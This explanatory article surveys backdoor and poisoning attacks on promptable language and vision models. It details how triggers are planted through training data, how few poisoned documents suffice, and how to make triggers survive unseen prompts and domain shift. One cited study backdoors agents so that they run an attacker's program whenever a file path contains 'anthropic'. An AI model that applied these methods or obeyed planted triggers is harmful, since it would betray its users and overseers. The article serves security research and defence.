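# How in-context learning exposes language and vision models to prompt-dependent attacks

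## What are in-context learning and a backdoor?

In-context learning is a model's ability to perform a task that it infers from its prompt, without any change to its weights. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into the weights and that appears only when the input contains a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger. Researchers first studied backdoors in models trained for a single task, such as reading road signs. In language models and a newer family of vision models, the prompt sets the task each time, so an attack may work under one prompt and fail under another. Some attackers also do not need to change the weights.

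### Learning from the prompt

A short prompt for sorting film reviews is enough to show the ability at work:

```
Review: The plot drags badly. Verdict: Negative
Review: I would happily see it again. Verdict: Positive
Review: The whole cast is a delight. Verdict:
```

A language model continues text by computing a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Given these three lines, a good model gives "Positive" a higher probability than "Negative". The prompt never mentions sentiment, but the two finished lines demonstrate the task, and the model applies it to the third.

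Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, use a prompt of the same kind and separate its parts. The two finished lines are demonstrations: worked examples, each an input with its output. "Positive" and "Negative" are the label words, which stand for the two classes; "good" and "bad" would have served too. The format is the fixed wording around each example, here "Review" and "Verdict". The last review is the query, the new input that the user wants handled. Everything else the model receives is the context, and in a working product that can include instructions, retrieved documents and earlier turns of a conversation as well as demonstrations. In symbols, the predicted class is

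$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y}\; h_\theta\big(l(y) \mid C, x\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $C$ for the context, $x$ for the query, $l(y)$ for the label word of class $y$, and $h_\theta$ for the score that the model gives that word as the next one. Only $C$ and $x$ differ from one use to the next. If the user replaces the reviews with English sentences and their French translations, the same $\theta$ yields a translator. Smaller changes matter too: Kandpal and colleagues note that accuracy can shift with the format, the label words and even the order of the demonstrations.

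The name "in-context learning" comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. Researchers had usually adapted language models to a task by fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the weights, typically on thousands of labelled examples or more. Brown and colleagues instead put demonstrations in the prompt, usually 10 to 100, because that was how many fitted in GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with as many as would fit. They left open whether a model learns a task from scratch from the demonstrations or recognises it from training.

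That was six years ago, and developers now use demonstrations largely to shape how a capable model answers. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to the company's current Claude models, ranks examples among the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure. It also gives advice for inputs of more than 20,000 tokens, nearly ten times GPT-3's context window. Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* explains that the model looks for patterns in the examples and applies them to its response. Anthropic's guide warns that examples should vary enough to keep Claude from picking up unintended patterns. The warning concerns unintentional mistakes, but an attacker can exploit the same weakness, because a pattern in the demonstrations can steer the output even if the developer didn't put it there or notice it.

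The effect of in-context learning lasts only as long as the prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes this learning as happening at inference time, when the model answers questions, and likens its transience to "long-term memory loss". A bad demonstration can therefore do harm only while it is in the context, unlike a bad training example, which can permanently change the model's weights.

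### The same ability in images

Visual in-context learning replaces the written demonstrations with pairs of images. Halady, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?*, describe the problem as an analogy: one image becomes another, and the model must put the query through the same change. Amir Bar and colleagues turned this into a fill-in-the-blank exercise in *Visual Prompting via Image Inpainting* (2022). Their model receives a single picture made of four, with one cell empty:

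| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| Example photograph | The result wanted for that photograph |
| Query photograph | Blank, for the model to fill in |

If the top row pairs a grainy photograph with a clean copy, the model should fill the blank with a clean copy of the query. If it pairs a street scene with a depth map, the model should produce a depth map of the query instead.

Models acquire this skill by filling in hidden parts of pictures. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Images Speak in Images*, trained a model called Painter on two input images from the same task, each with its correct output. They divided the pictures into small patches, hid some of the output patches and had the model reconstruct the missing pixels. Hiding about 75% of the output patches worked well. The training penalty counts only the hidden pixels, so the model reduces it by inferring them from the inputs and the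 visible parts of the outputs. When the model is used, the mask covers the query's entire output image. Some language models learn in a similar way, from sentences with words blanked out.

The output is an image because vision tasks share no common vocabulary. A sentiment label and a French translation are both text, so a language model can produce either by predicting tokens. Depth estimation needs a distance for every pixel and segmentation needs a category, and researchers used to build separate output components for each task. Wang and colleagues recast all of these outputs as colour pictures. For depth, they scale distances of 0 to 10 metres to brightness values of 0 to 255, so a wall 5 metres away appears mid-grey. For a dataset with 150 object categories, they write each category number as three base-6 digits, multiply each digit by 42 to keep the colours apart, and assign one result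 to each colour channel. Category 100 is 244 in base 6, so its colour is (84, 168, 168). Software then converts the predicted colours back into distances or categories.

If a category always has the same colour, a model can memorise the palette and make little use of the example pair. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore trained their segmentation model, SegGPT, with random colours for each sample, so that only the example pair showed which colour meant what. On a benchmark of objects outside its training data, with one example pair per task, SegGPT scored 85.6 on a 100-point measure of the overlap between predicted and true regions, against 61.7 for Painter.

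It is doubtful, though, how far these models infer new tasks. Halady and colleagues tested six of them, including Painter, on 106 combinations of task and dataset, and concluded that most use the context to select a task they were trained on. Bar and colleagues' model was one of two exceptions, and SegGPT was not tested. When Painter received a demonstration of noise removal on dark images, it often brightened the query instead, because its training had also included brightening dark photographs. This limitation does little to hinder an attacker, because the context still determines what the model does, and hidden behaviour can depend on a task the model selects as well as on one it infers.

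### A backdoor in a model with one task

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes the basic backdoor attack. Training a large network is expensive, so many users hire an outside firm to do it or download a finished model. A careful user then measures the model's accuracy on images held back from training and rejects it if it does badly. The attacker needs a model that passes this test but still lets the attacker control its output on chosen inputs.

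The method needs no change to the network's design. The attacker copies some of the training images, adds a small patch to each copy, gives the copies a false label and trains the network on the whole collection. A network that fits this collection classifies ordinary images correctly but gives images with the patch the false label. In one experiment, Gu and colleagues trained a network on photographs of American road signs, using a yellow square about the size of a sticky note as the trigger and "speed limit" as the false label for stop signs. The network's average accuracy on unaltered signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the altered images. When the square was added, it classified 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a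 speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The held-back images could not reveal the backdoor because none of them contained a yellow square. However, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the sign networks that became active only when the trigger was present. The backdoor also partly survived retraining. After they retrained a backdoored network to recognise Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger.

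This is a static backdoor. Training fixes both the task and the trigger's effect, and the trigger alone activates the backdoor. The network always classifies a sign with the yellow square as a speed limit sign, because classifying signs is its only task.

### Poisoning rate, clean accuracy and attack success rate

The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker has altered. Gu and colleagues' attack on a network for handwritten digits worked at a rate of 10%, but much lower rates can be enough. In *Context is the Key*, Abad, Picek and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in a four-image vision model with 121 poisoned samples out of about 191,000, or 0.06%. Some researchers divide the number of poisoned samples by the number of clean samples and others by the total, so a rate of 10% by the first method is 9.1% by the second, while a rate of 0.06% is practically the same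 by either.

Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's chosen output, counting only inputs that don't already belong to the attacker's chosen class.

Imagine a test set of 1,000 photographs, of which 200 show speed-limit signs and 800 show other signs. Without the patch, a backdoored network classifies 940 of them correctly, so its clean accuracy is 94%. The tester now adds the patch to every photograph and sets aside the 200 speed-limit signs, for which "speed limit" is simply the right answer. Of the other 800, the network labels 720 as speed limits:

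$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{940}{1000} = 94\%, \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \frac{720}{800} = 90\%.$$

If the tester had kept the 200 in and the network had labelled all of them "speed limit", the rate would have been 920 out of 1,000, or 92%, which overstates the attack's success. The larger the chosen class, the larger the overstatement. Kandpal and colleagues leave that class out. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, define the rate as successes divided by the size of the triggered test set, so a reader has to check what that set contains. A model without a backdoor also makes mistakes. If it labels 24 of the same 800 photographs as speed limits, its "attack success rate" is 3%, and only the difference between the two models' rates can be attributed to the backdoor.

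Attack success rate classifies each output as either what the attacker chose or something else. Abad and colleagues argue that this does not suit four-image models, which return pictures that can be slightly worse or ruined. They instead measure how much the picture's quality falls when the trigger is present, using a quality measure suited to the task.

### Where an attacker can act

The weights are the first target available to an attacker, who can corrupt them before deployment by poisoning training data or releasing a tampered model for others to download. Kandpal and colleagues fine-tuned language models so that a trigger word in the query would make them output the attacker's chosen label when the prompt specified one particular task, such as sentiment classification.

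An attacker can also change the context instead of the weights. If someone altered the demonstrations in the film-review prompt, an untampered model could misjudge the third review because it would follow the altered pattern. Zhao and colleagues count some of these attacks as backdoors "without fine-tuning". Although both kinds of attack can be called backdoors, they need different fixes. A defender can delete a poisoned demonstration from the prompt but has to retrain or replace a model with poisoned weights.

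An attack can also target the query. In *Query-Only Prompt-Agnostic Attacks on Visual In-Context Learning*, Hu, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) make small changes to the pixels of a query image so that objects fade into the background of the model's output. Their attacker has black-box access, which means seeing only the model's outputs; white-box access would include the weights. The attacker also doesn't see the deployment prompt, the context that the system's operator will use when the altered image arrives.

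A backdoor also needs the query, because the trigger has to appear somewhere in the input. In Abad and colleagues' attack, the victim supplies the example pair and the model fills the blank, so the attacker can place the trigger only in the one remaining cell of the four, the query photograph. An attacker plants a backdoor once, during training, and can then use the same trigger on many images, whereas Hu and colleagues' attacker needs no earlier access to the model but has to compute a new alteration for every image.

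## What changes when the prompt decides the task?

A network that classifies road signs computes a single function $f(x)$ of a photograph $x$, so an attacker who controls the training only has to make $f(x)$ wrong whenever $x$ contains the trigger. A promptable model computes $f(x; P)$, where $x$ is the query and $P$ is the rest of the prompt. Somebody else writes $P$ after the attacker has fixed the weights, so the hidden behaviour has to work under prompts the attacker has never seen.

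A simple task allows a great many prompts. Suppose a user picks four demonstrations from 1,000 labelled film reviews. Order matters, so there are 1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 possible choices, or about 994 billion, even if the format stays the same. An attacker can train on only a tiny sample of these and needs the behaviour to carry over to the rest.

### Success under every reasonable prompt

Kandpal and colleagues turned this requirement into a definition. Their attacker starts with a pretrained model with weights $\theta$. The attacker chooses a target task $T$ (such as sentiment classification), a function $t$ that inserts the trigger into a text, and a target class $y_t$ (such as "negative"). Further training produces new weights $\hat\theta$. $F_\theta(x; P)$ denotes the model's answer to input $x$ under prompt $P$. The new weights must meet three conditions for every reasonable prompt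 $P$.

1. On triggered inputs from the target task, the model almost always gives the attacker's class:
$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim T}\big[F_{\hat\theta}(t(x); P) = y_t\big] \approx 1$$

2. On clean inputs from the target task, it is at least as accurate as the original model:
$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim T}\big[F_{\hat\theta}(x; P) = y\big] \;\ge\; \Pr_{(x,y)\sim T}\big[F_{\theta}(x; P) = y\big]$$

3. When the prompt sets an auxiliary task, meaning any task other than $T$, it does at least as well as the original model:
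$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim T_{\text{aux}}}\big[S(F_{\hat\theta}(x; P), y)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim T_{\text{aux}}}\big[S(F_{\theta}(x; P), y)\big]$$

Here $S$ is a score suited to the auxiliary task. For classification it is accuracy, and for translation it can be BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. The third condition is strict, and Kandpal and colleagues' backdoored models often failed to meet it on translation.

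The backdoor only has to work under "reasonable" prompts, meaning those that give the model non-trivial accuracy on the target task. This makes the attacker's job easier, though few users would keep a prompt that leaves the model guessing. The definition sets no threshold for "non-trivial", so two testers could disagree about whether a backdoor's failure under a mediocre prompt counts.

### The case that the conditions leave out

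Take a model that can classify sentiment or translate, and an attacker who has chosen sentiment. The trigger may be present or absent under either task, which gives four cases:

| Task set by the prompt | Trigger | Static backdoor | Task-specific backdoor | Task-agnostic backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (attacker's choice) | Absent | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| Sentiment (attacker's choice) | Present | Attacker's output | Attacker's output | Attacker's output |
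| Translation (auxiliary) | Absent | No such task | Normal | Normal |
| Translation (auxiliary) | Present | No such task | Normal | Attacker's output |

A static backdoor has no entry for translation because its model performs only one task. The other two columns differ only in the last row, and none of the three conditions covers that row. A model that obeyed the trigger under every prompt could therefore satisfy the whole definition, even though Kandpal and colleagues wanted a backdoor with minimal effect outside the target task. Abad and colleagues pointed out that the earlier experiments had not measured triggered inputs on auxiliary tasks. A fourth condition would close the gap:

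$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim T_{\text{aux}}}\big[S(F_{\hat\theta}(t(x); P), y)\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim T_{\text{aux}}}\big[S(F_{\theta}(t(x); P), y)\big]$$

In words, the trigger should do no more harm to a translation than the same stray word does in an untampered model.

The table also shows that a task-agnostic backdoor, like a static one, makes the model misbehave whenever the trigger is present. It is harder to build because it has to work on tasks that the attacker never poisoned, including tasks the model was never trained on.

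Some attacks have no separate trigger and depend only on the task the user requests. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) studied models fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples from 20 tasks and between 10 and 50 poisoned examples from one other task, such as writing a short verse. Each poisoned response contained something the attacker wanted to promote, such as a place name. A user who later asks such a model for a verse may get the place name too, although the request contains no odd word or symbol that a defender could search for.

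### Open-ended tasks and outputs

Abad and colleagues say that backdoors that use in-context learning differ from classic backdoors in four ways: the tasks are open-ended, the backdoor can spread to tasks the attacker did not poison, the threat model is new, and the metrics are new.

In a classic attack on an image classifier, the wrong answer is one of the classes in the dataset, and the attacker knows them all. With a promptable vision model, a user can introduce a task the model has never seen by supplying an example pair. The attacker can also pick an output that belongs to no real task, such as the plain green image that Abad and colleagues chose.

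Because the damage spreads between tasks, an attacker with no data for task A can harm it by poisoning task B. Abad and colleagues consider this impossible with common backdoors in computer vision, where there is no second task to reach. This spread also changes the threat model, the assumptions about what the attacker knows and wants. In the usual threat model, the attacker targets a task or class in the training data, but here the target may be a task that first appears after the model's release.

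The new metric expresses the loss of picture quality as a percentage. If $s_{\text{clean}}$ is an untampered model's score on clean inputs and $s_{\text{trig}}$ is the backdoored model's score on triggered ones, then

$$\Delta = \frac{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{trig}}}{s_{\text{clean}}} \times 100.$$

A fall from 0.80 to 0.52, for example, is a degradation of 35%. To decide how much degradation counts as a successful attack, Abad and colleagues blended green into ordinary photographs and tested an image classifier on them. With 40% green, the classifier's accuracy fell from 72.63% to about 50%, while a standard measure of similarity to the original picture fell by about 30%. They therefore count degradation of more than 30% as a successful attack. That threshold is based on one kind of damage and one use of the pictures, classification, so it is a rough guide at best for a depth map that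 steers a robot.

Of the four differences, open-ended tasks and spread depend on the prompt, and the new threat model follows from them. The need for a graded metric does not come from prompting, because a network that only removed noise from photographs would also return better or worse pictures, and a tester would need the same kind of metric for it.

Models that answer questions about images allow another attack of this kind. Tran and Nguyen (2026), in *Phantasia*, trained such models to answer a hidden question whenever the image contained the trigger. If $q$ is the user's question and $q_t$ the attacker's, the backdoored model satisfies

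$$f(t(x); q) = f(x; q_t).$$

They give the example of a driving system that requests the closest object and receives the second-closest. The trigger in effect replaces the prompt, which is possible only in a model that takes prompts. The answer also varies with the scene, so a filter has no fixed phrase to catch. When Tran and Nguyen removed out-of-place words from the outputs of two older attacks that insert fixed phrases, the success rates fell from 98.2% to 1.8% and from 93.2% to 2.9%.

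Abad and colleagues call behaviour that changes with the prompt "dynamic", but the word already had another meaning in this field. Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020) used it for triggers whose pattern and position vary from one image to the next, in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They varied the triggers because a defender who obtains one image with a fixed trigger can cut the trigger out and use it to repair the model. Their triggers worked almost every time, and the backdoored classifiers were about 92% accurate on a standard set of small photographs, compared with 92.4% for a clean classifier. Each classifier had a single task, so these backdoors are static in the sense used here.

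### Is the task only another part of the trigger?

One could argue that prompting changes nothing fundamental, because the prompt and the query can be joined into one input, $z = (P, x)$, which makes $f(x; P)$ an ordinary function $f(z)$. A task-specific backdoor then has a trigger with two parts, a secret word and a prompt that sets the task the backdoor targets.

Compound triggers are not new. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) placed one common word in the instruction and another in the text to be classified, and trained models to misbehave only when both were present. They also trained on counterexamples that contained only some of the trigger words and kept the correct answer. With $n$ words, each tied to its own part of the prompt, there are $2^n - 2$ incomplete sets to rule out, which is 2 for two words and 14 for four.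 On a dataset of emotional messages, with 3% of the training data poisoned, the attack on LLaMA-7B succeeded every time, and incomplete sets triggered it in fewer than 2.06% of cases.

*MetaBackdoor* (2026) combines a trigger word with a minimum input length and trains on all four combinations of the two, much like the rows of the table above. In *Not All Prompts Are Secure* (2024), an extra token switches on a vision model's backdoor. Without that token, the model handles even a triggered image normally. *LoRAScan* (2026) lists conditions that are less like passwords, such as a topic or a stated year.

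The sceptic is right that "this word and this task" is logically a conjunction like the others, but it poses a different practical problem for the attacker. Huang and colleagues' attacker chooses both words and can insert them exactly. In a task-specific attack, the user unknowingly supplies half of the trigger, in wording the attacker can't predict. The backdoor has to treat both "Is this review positive?" and "Would the writer recommend the film?" as sentiment classification. A backdoor that responds to a topic also has to recognise meaning, so this is partly a difference of degree.

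The spread of backdoors between tasks is harder to fit into the sceptic's account. An attacker with two secret words can list every incomplete set and train the model not to respond to it, but can't do the same for every task a user might set. Related tasks draw on the same abilities, so behaviour trained on one can leak into another. *ShadowCoT* (2025) measured this with backdoors that corrupt a language model's step-by-step reasoning. A backdoor trained only on algebra problems succeeded 33.1% of the time on a separate set of arithmetic word problems, and one trained on mathematical proofs succeeded 30.3% of the time on commonsense questions. Abad and colleagues found similar leakage between vision tasks. An attacker who wants a backdoor to work only on a chosen task may therefore find that it also affects others, while one who wants to disrupt many tasks can affect some of them without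 training on each one.

Finally, in the attacks "without fine-tuning" that Zhao and colleagues survey, the attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and replaces $P$ with an altered prompt $P'$, so that $F_\theta(x; P') = y_t$. The sceptic can call $P'$ a trigger too, but then every model that learns from demonstrations has a backdoor, and a defender who inspects the weights has nothing to find. For a defender, it is more useful to separate the attacks by where they sit:

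| | Static backdoor | Prompt-dependent backdoor in the weights | Poisoned context |
|---|---|---|---|
| What activates it | The trigger | The trigger, under a prompt that sets a vulnerable task | The altered text, sometimes together with a trigger in the query |
| Where it sits | Weights | Weights | Prompt |
| How long it lasts | Until retraining removes it or the operator replaces the model | Until retraining removes it or the operator replaces the model | As long as the altered text stays in the context |
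| What access it needs | Training data or weights | Training data or weights | A way to write into the context |

### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

Developers train language models largely on public web pages, which almost anyone can write, so an attacker may be able to add to the training data without special access. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would become impractical as datasets grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models received more data, at about 20 tokens per weight in the main runs. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. Each of these documents contained a trigger followed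 by random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. Souly and colleagues measured the result by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably degraded text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in the successful attacks. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The same number of documents probably works at every size because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean data.

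The pattern also held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples and changed little when the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

The percentage of poisoned examples can matter as well as the count. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave models a hidden preference for a chosen subject, such as Catholicism, by training them on short answers that never mentioned it. Using 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as using 4,000 among 10,000, which suggests that the effect depended on the percentage. Both this result and the earlier one can be right, because these tests used no trigger, and clean examples may counteract a general preference in a way that they don't counteract a response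 to a rare string.

Souly and colleagues also left open whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable product. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The hidden behaviour was to download and run an attacker's program. In one version, the trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", so a victim working on such files would supply the trigger without the attacker's help.

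With that trigger, the backdoor succeeded on 13.1% of test prompts in the smallest model (0.6 billion weights), 51.9% in the middle one (1.7 billion) and 92.7% in the largest (4 billion). A rare string of symbols inserted into the prompt worked on only 10.5% of test prompts in the largest model. A prompt counted as a success if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts, so the chance on any single attempt is lower. On ordinary command-line requests without the trigger, the agents never ran it.

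A poisoning rate of 0.1% is 100 million tokens, far more than Souly and colleagues needed to produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues also tried lower rates, with one training run each. The lower rates included 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the size of Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. At that rate, the largest model still ran the command on some prompts, but the attack was much less reliable than at 0.1%.

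The attacker in these experiments did not know the format of the finished agent's prompts, including the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Hu and colleagues wrote some of the poison as mock conversations in 32 formats, none of which matched the agent's own. They wrote the rest as ordinary documents that stated the hidden rule in prose, and these worked at least as well as the conversations for every trigger and model size. Their explanation is that the model learns to imitate the responses in mock conversations, but learns a stated rule more like a fact, which it can apply in a format it has never seen.

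## Does a planted backdoor survive prompts its maker never saw?

Kandpal and colleagues ran the first experiments on this question in 2023. They used three openly available language models, GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion weights, GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion, and GPT-J with 6 billion. These were close to the best models of their size at the time, though far weaker than today's. For each of four tasks, they planted a backdoor in a separate copy of each model, which made twelve backdoored models. The tasks were to judge film reviews as positive or negative, and to sort news articles into four topics, questions into six types, and short texts from the DBPedia database into 14 categories, such as companies and plants. For the trigger, they picked a random token from the vocabulary and inserted it at a random point in the text.

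### One prompt in training, twelve in testing

As in *BadNets*, the training data for each backdoor mixed clean examples with triggered ones that had the attacker's label. All the training examples for a task shared one format and one set of label words. Each test prompt contained four demonstrations and used a different format, different label words or both.

Training minimised this quantity:

$$L(\hat\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{poison}}}\big[\log f_{\hat\theta}(y \mid x)\big] + \lambda\,\lVert\hat\theta-\theta\rVert_2$$

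The first term shrinks as the model gives more probability to the labels in the poisoned dataset $D_{\text{poison}}$. The second penalises distance from the original weights $\theta$, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each weight, and $\lambda$ sets how strong the penalty is. Many settings of the weights would fit the poisoned data, and the penalty favours one close to the original, where the model's other abilities are more likely to survive. Training could overwrite those abilities if $\lambda$ were zero, but if it were very large, the weights would barely move and no backdoor would form.

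The penalty also helped the backdoor carry over to new prompts. Without it, the trigger still worked under the training prompt but often failed under others. Kandpal and colleagues don't explain why. One plausible reason is that a small change to the weights has to build on what the model has already learned about sentiment, which other prompts also rely on, while a large change can create a response tied to one exact wording.

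The table gives the attack success rate under unseen prompts. The figures in brackets are for the untampered models.

| Target task | 1.3 billion weights | 2.7 billion | 6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (2 classes) | 48% (31%) | 99% (4%) | 100% (3%) |
| News topics (4 classes) | 62% (34%) | 90% (40%) | 59% (10%) |
| Question types (6 classes) | 59% (1%) | 37% (0%) | 100% (2%) |
| DBPedia categories (14 classes) | 2% (1%) | 9% (1%) | 81% (3%) |

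On film reviews, the attack's success rate rose from 0.48 to 0.99 to 1.00 as the models grew, though the backdoor added only 17 points to the smallest model's rate. But the rate was lower for the largest model than for the middle one on news, and lower for the middle one than for the smallest on question types.

The 2% on DBPedia came from the smallest model, which was already a poor classifier under that prompt before the attack. Its accuracy on clean DBPedia texts fell from 39% to 15%, when random guessing would give 7%, so there was little working behaviour for the trigger to redirect. Such a prompt may not even count as "reasonable" under Kandpal and colleagues' definition.

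The researchers wrote 12 new prompts for film reviews. One differed from the training prompt only in the capitalization of its label words. Others framed the task as a story in which a friend asks whether to see the film and the model answers "yes" or "no". The 6-billion-weight model's backdoor succeeded more than 90% of the time under all 12, while the smaller models' results varied more. The other three tasks had only one unseen prompt each, so only the film reviews provide evidence that a backdoor can survive a wide range of wordings.

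Developers usually try several prompts and keep the most accurate. Kandpal and colleagues found that each model's most accurate prompt also gave nearly the highest attack success rate, so this practice helps the attacker. This is probably because the correct answer and the attacker's answer both depend on the model recognising the task. If a prompt is so vague that the model often ignores the review, the model will misjudge clean reviews and will also fail to answer "negative" reliably when the trigger appears. A clearer prompt improves both results, but a user who sees only the accuracy on clean reviews cannot tell that the attack has improved too.

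### The cost to other tasks

Kandpal and colleagues reported that most models kept at least 75% of their original performance on other tasks, but German-to-English translation was an exception. The sentiment backdoor lowered GPT-J's score from 28.5 BLEU points to 11.8, and the other three backdoors lowered it by between 7.9 and 9.5 points. All four backdoored versions of GPT-J therefore kept less than 75% of the original translation score, although the penalty was meant to prevent this kind of damage.

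In classification, GPT-J with the sentiment backdoor fell from 82% to 60% on news topics, while the version with the question-type backdoor improved by 10 points on DBPedia. A buyer who compared the sentiment model's translations with the original model's would notice a problem, even without knowing about the trigger.

All of these scores come from inputs without the trigger, so they cannot show whether the trigger disturbs other tasks too.

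### When the user's pictures look different

The prompts in these tests were new, but the training and test reviews came from the same dataset. An attacker who has never seen the user's data can't count on such a close match. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) studied attacks without that match in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*. Vision-language models take a picture and a question and answer in text. The main target was OpenFlamingo, which had to describe pictures. The attacker wanted its descriptions to mention a banana whenever the trigger was present.

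To create a mismatch, Liang and colleagues altered the attacker's training data in one respect at a time. They used an image generator to repaint the pictures in an expressionist style or in a cold-coloured, detailed style that they call realism. They also used a language model to shorten or lengthen the questions or the answers. They then poisoned 5% of the altered data, fine-tuned the model on all of it and tested the result on ordinary photographs. They tried ten established attacks, six of which put a trigger in the picture:

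| Trigger | Success after training on expressionist pictures | Success after training on realist pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch of noise | 7.7% | 14.3% |
| Faint noise over the whole picture | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Faint low-frequency pattern | 51.5% | 1.0% |
| Slight warping of the picture | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Pattern computed for each picture | 32.7% | 7.5% |
| Optimised patch plus words in the question | 97.4% | 39.9% |

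The patch is essentially the *BadNets* attack, which works very well when the training and test pictures match. Here it nearly always failed, while faint noise over the whole picture remained almost as effective. Liang and colleagues attribute the poorer results with realist pictures to a larger mismatch, but their own measure of mismatch was almost the same for the two styles (0.604 and 0.597 on a scale from 0 to 1).

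The patch was still a usable trigger. Leaving 2% of the training pictures in their original style raised its success rate from 7.7% to 87.6% with expressionist pictures and from 14.3% to 44.5% with realist ones. Heat maps of the failed attacks showed that the patch still influenced the model, but less than the rest of the photograph did. Liang and colleagues argue that a model trained only on repainted pictures doesn't learn to separate the patch from the painting style around it. A few ordinary photographs are enough for it to learn this, so an attacker needs only a rough idea of what the user's pictures look like.

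Changes to the questions mattered much less. On a second set of photographs, triggers made of rare characters, odd words or a stray sentence succeeded at least 96.9% of the time, whether the attacker had trained on longer or shorter questions. When the trigger was a question rewritten in Shakespearean English, the attack succeeded only 13.4% and 23.5% of the time in those two cases. Unlike a rare string, a question's style changes when someone rephrases it. Changing the length of the training answers did little harm to most attacks and helped some.

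Liang and colleagues measure how well an attack travels by dividing its success rate on the user's data by its rate on the attacker's data, with a maximum of 1. An attack that works 80% of the time on the attacker's data and 20% on the user's would score 0.25. (The formula in the paper has the two rates the wrong way round, but the published scores fit this version.)

To strengthen the attack, Liang and colleagues used a conspicuous pattern that doesn't depend on the picture or the model. They placed it over the parts of the picture that most influence the correct answer, so that it would compete directly with them. They report that, across three models and both styles, this raised the average score from 0.318 for the simple patch to 0.682. The individual scores they list average about 0.27 and 0.61, a similar gain. Most of the gain came from OpenFlamingo and Otter, where the new trigger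 scored about 0.8. On BLIP-2 it scored 0.21 and 0.26. Faint noise over the whole picture still did better, averaging 0.986, although they consider it less stealthy.

They also tried a more realistic fine-tuning set of 350,000 examples from several sources, with varied pictures and text. With 0.2% of the set poisoned, or about 700 examples, the simple patch succeeded 81.3% of the time and the new trigger 95.3%. The near-total failures in the table above therefore seem to happen only when the training data is uniformly unlike the user's, which is less likely in a large mixed collection.

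### Poisoning a task in newer language models

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open-weight language models newer than OpenFlamingo and GPT-J, from five families and with 2 to 32 billion weights. Their attack, like the one in *Localize-and-Detect*, has no trigger word. Instead, a request for the poisoned task sets off the behaviour. Each training set contained 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned examples of one task, such as writing a poem from a title. The poisoned poems mentioned a year, an animal, a place or a person's name that the attacker had chosen.

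Sun and colleagues tried 16 versions of the attack on each model and checked 500 new poems each time. On average, 38.8% of the poems contained the attacker's content. With the attacker's best version, the rate exceeded 70% for 11 of the 12 models and reached 91.5% for Qwen-3-8B. On a separate set of 50 clean tasks, the content appeared in 0.47% of answers on average, and in no more than 6.6% for any single model and version. Scores on three standard benchmarks changed by about one point. These side effects are much smaller than those in Kandpal and colleagues' translation scores, but the 50 tasks were varied, and the rate could be higher on the few that most resemble writing poems.

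When the attacker wanted one fixed word to appear, poisoned examples that mentioned it five times had a success rate of 57.7%, compared with 26.0% for a single mention. Longer texts were harder to poison. With one mention, the success rate fell from 33.7% for texts of 100 words to 11.4% for texts of 1,000 words. The rate also varied by task, averaging 38.8% for poems but only 12.3% for stories that had to include a list of given facts, probably because such stories leave less room for additions.

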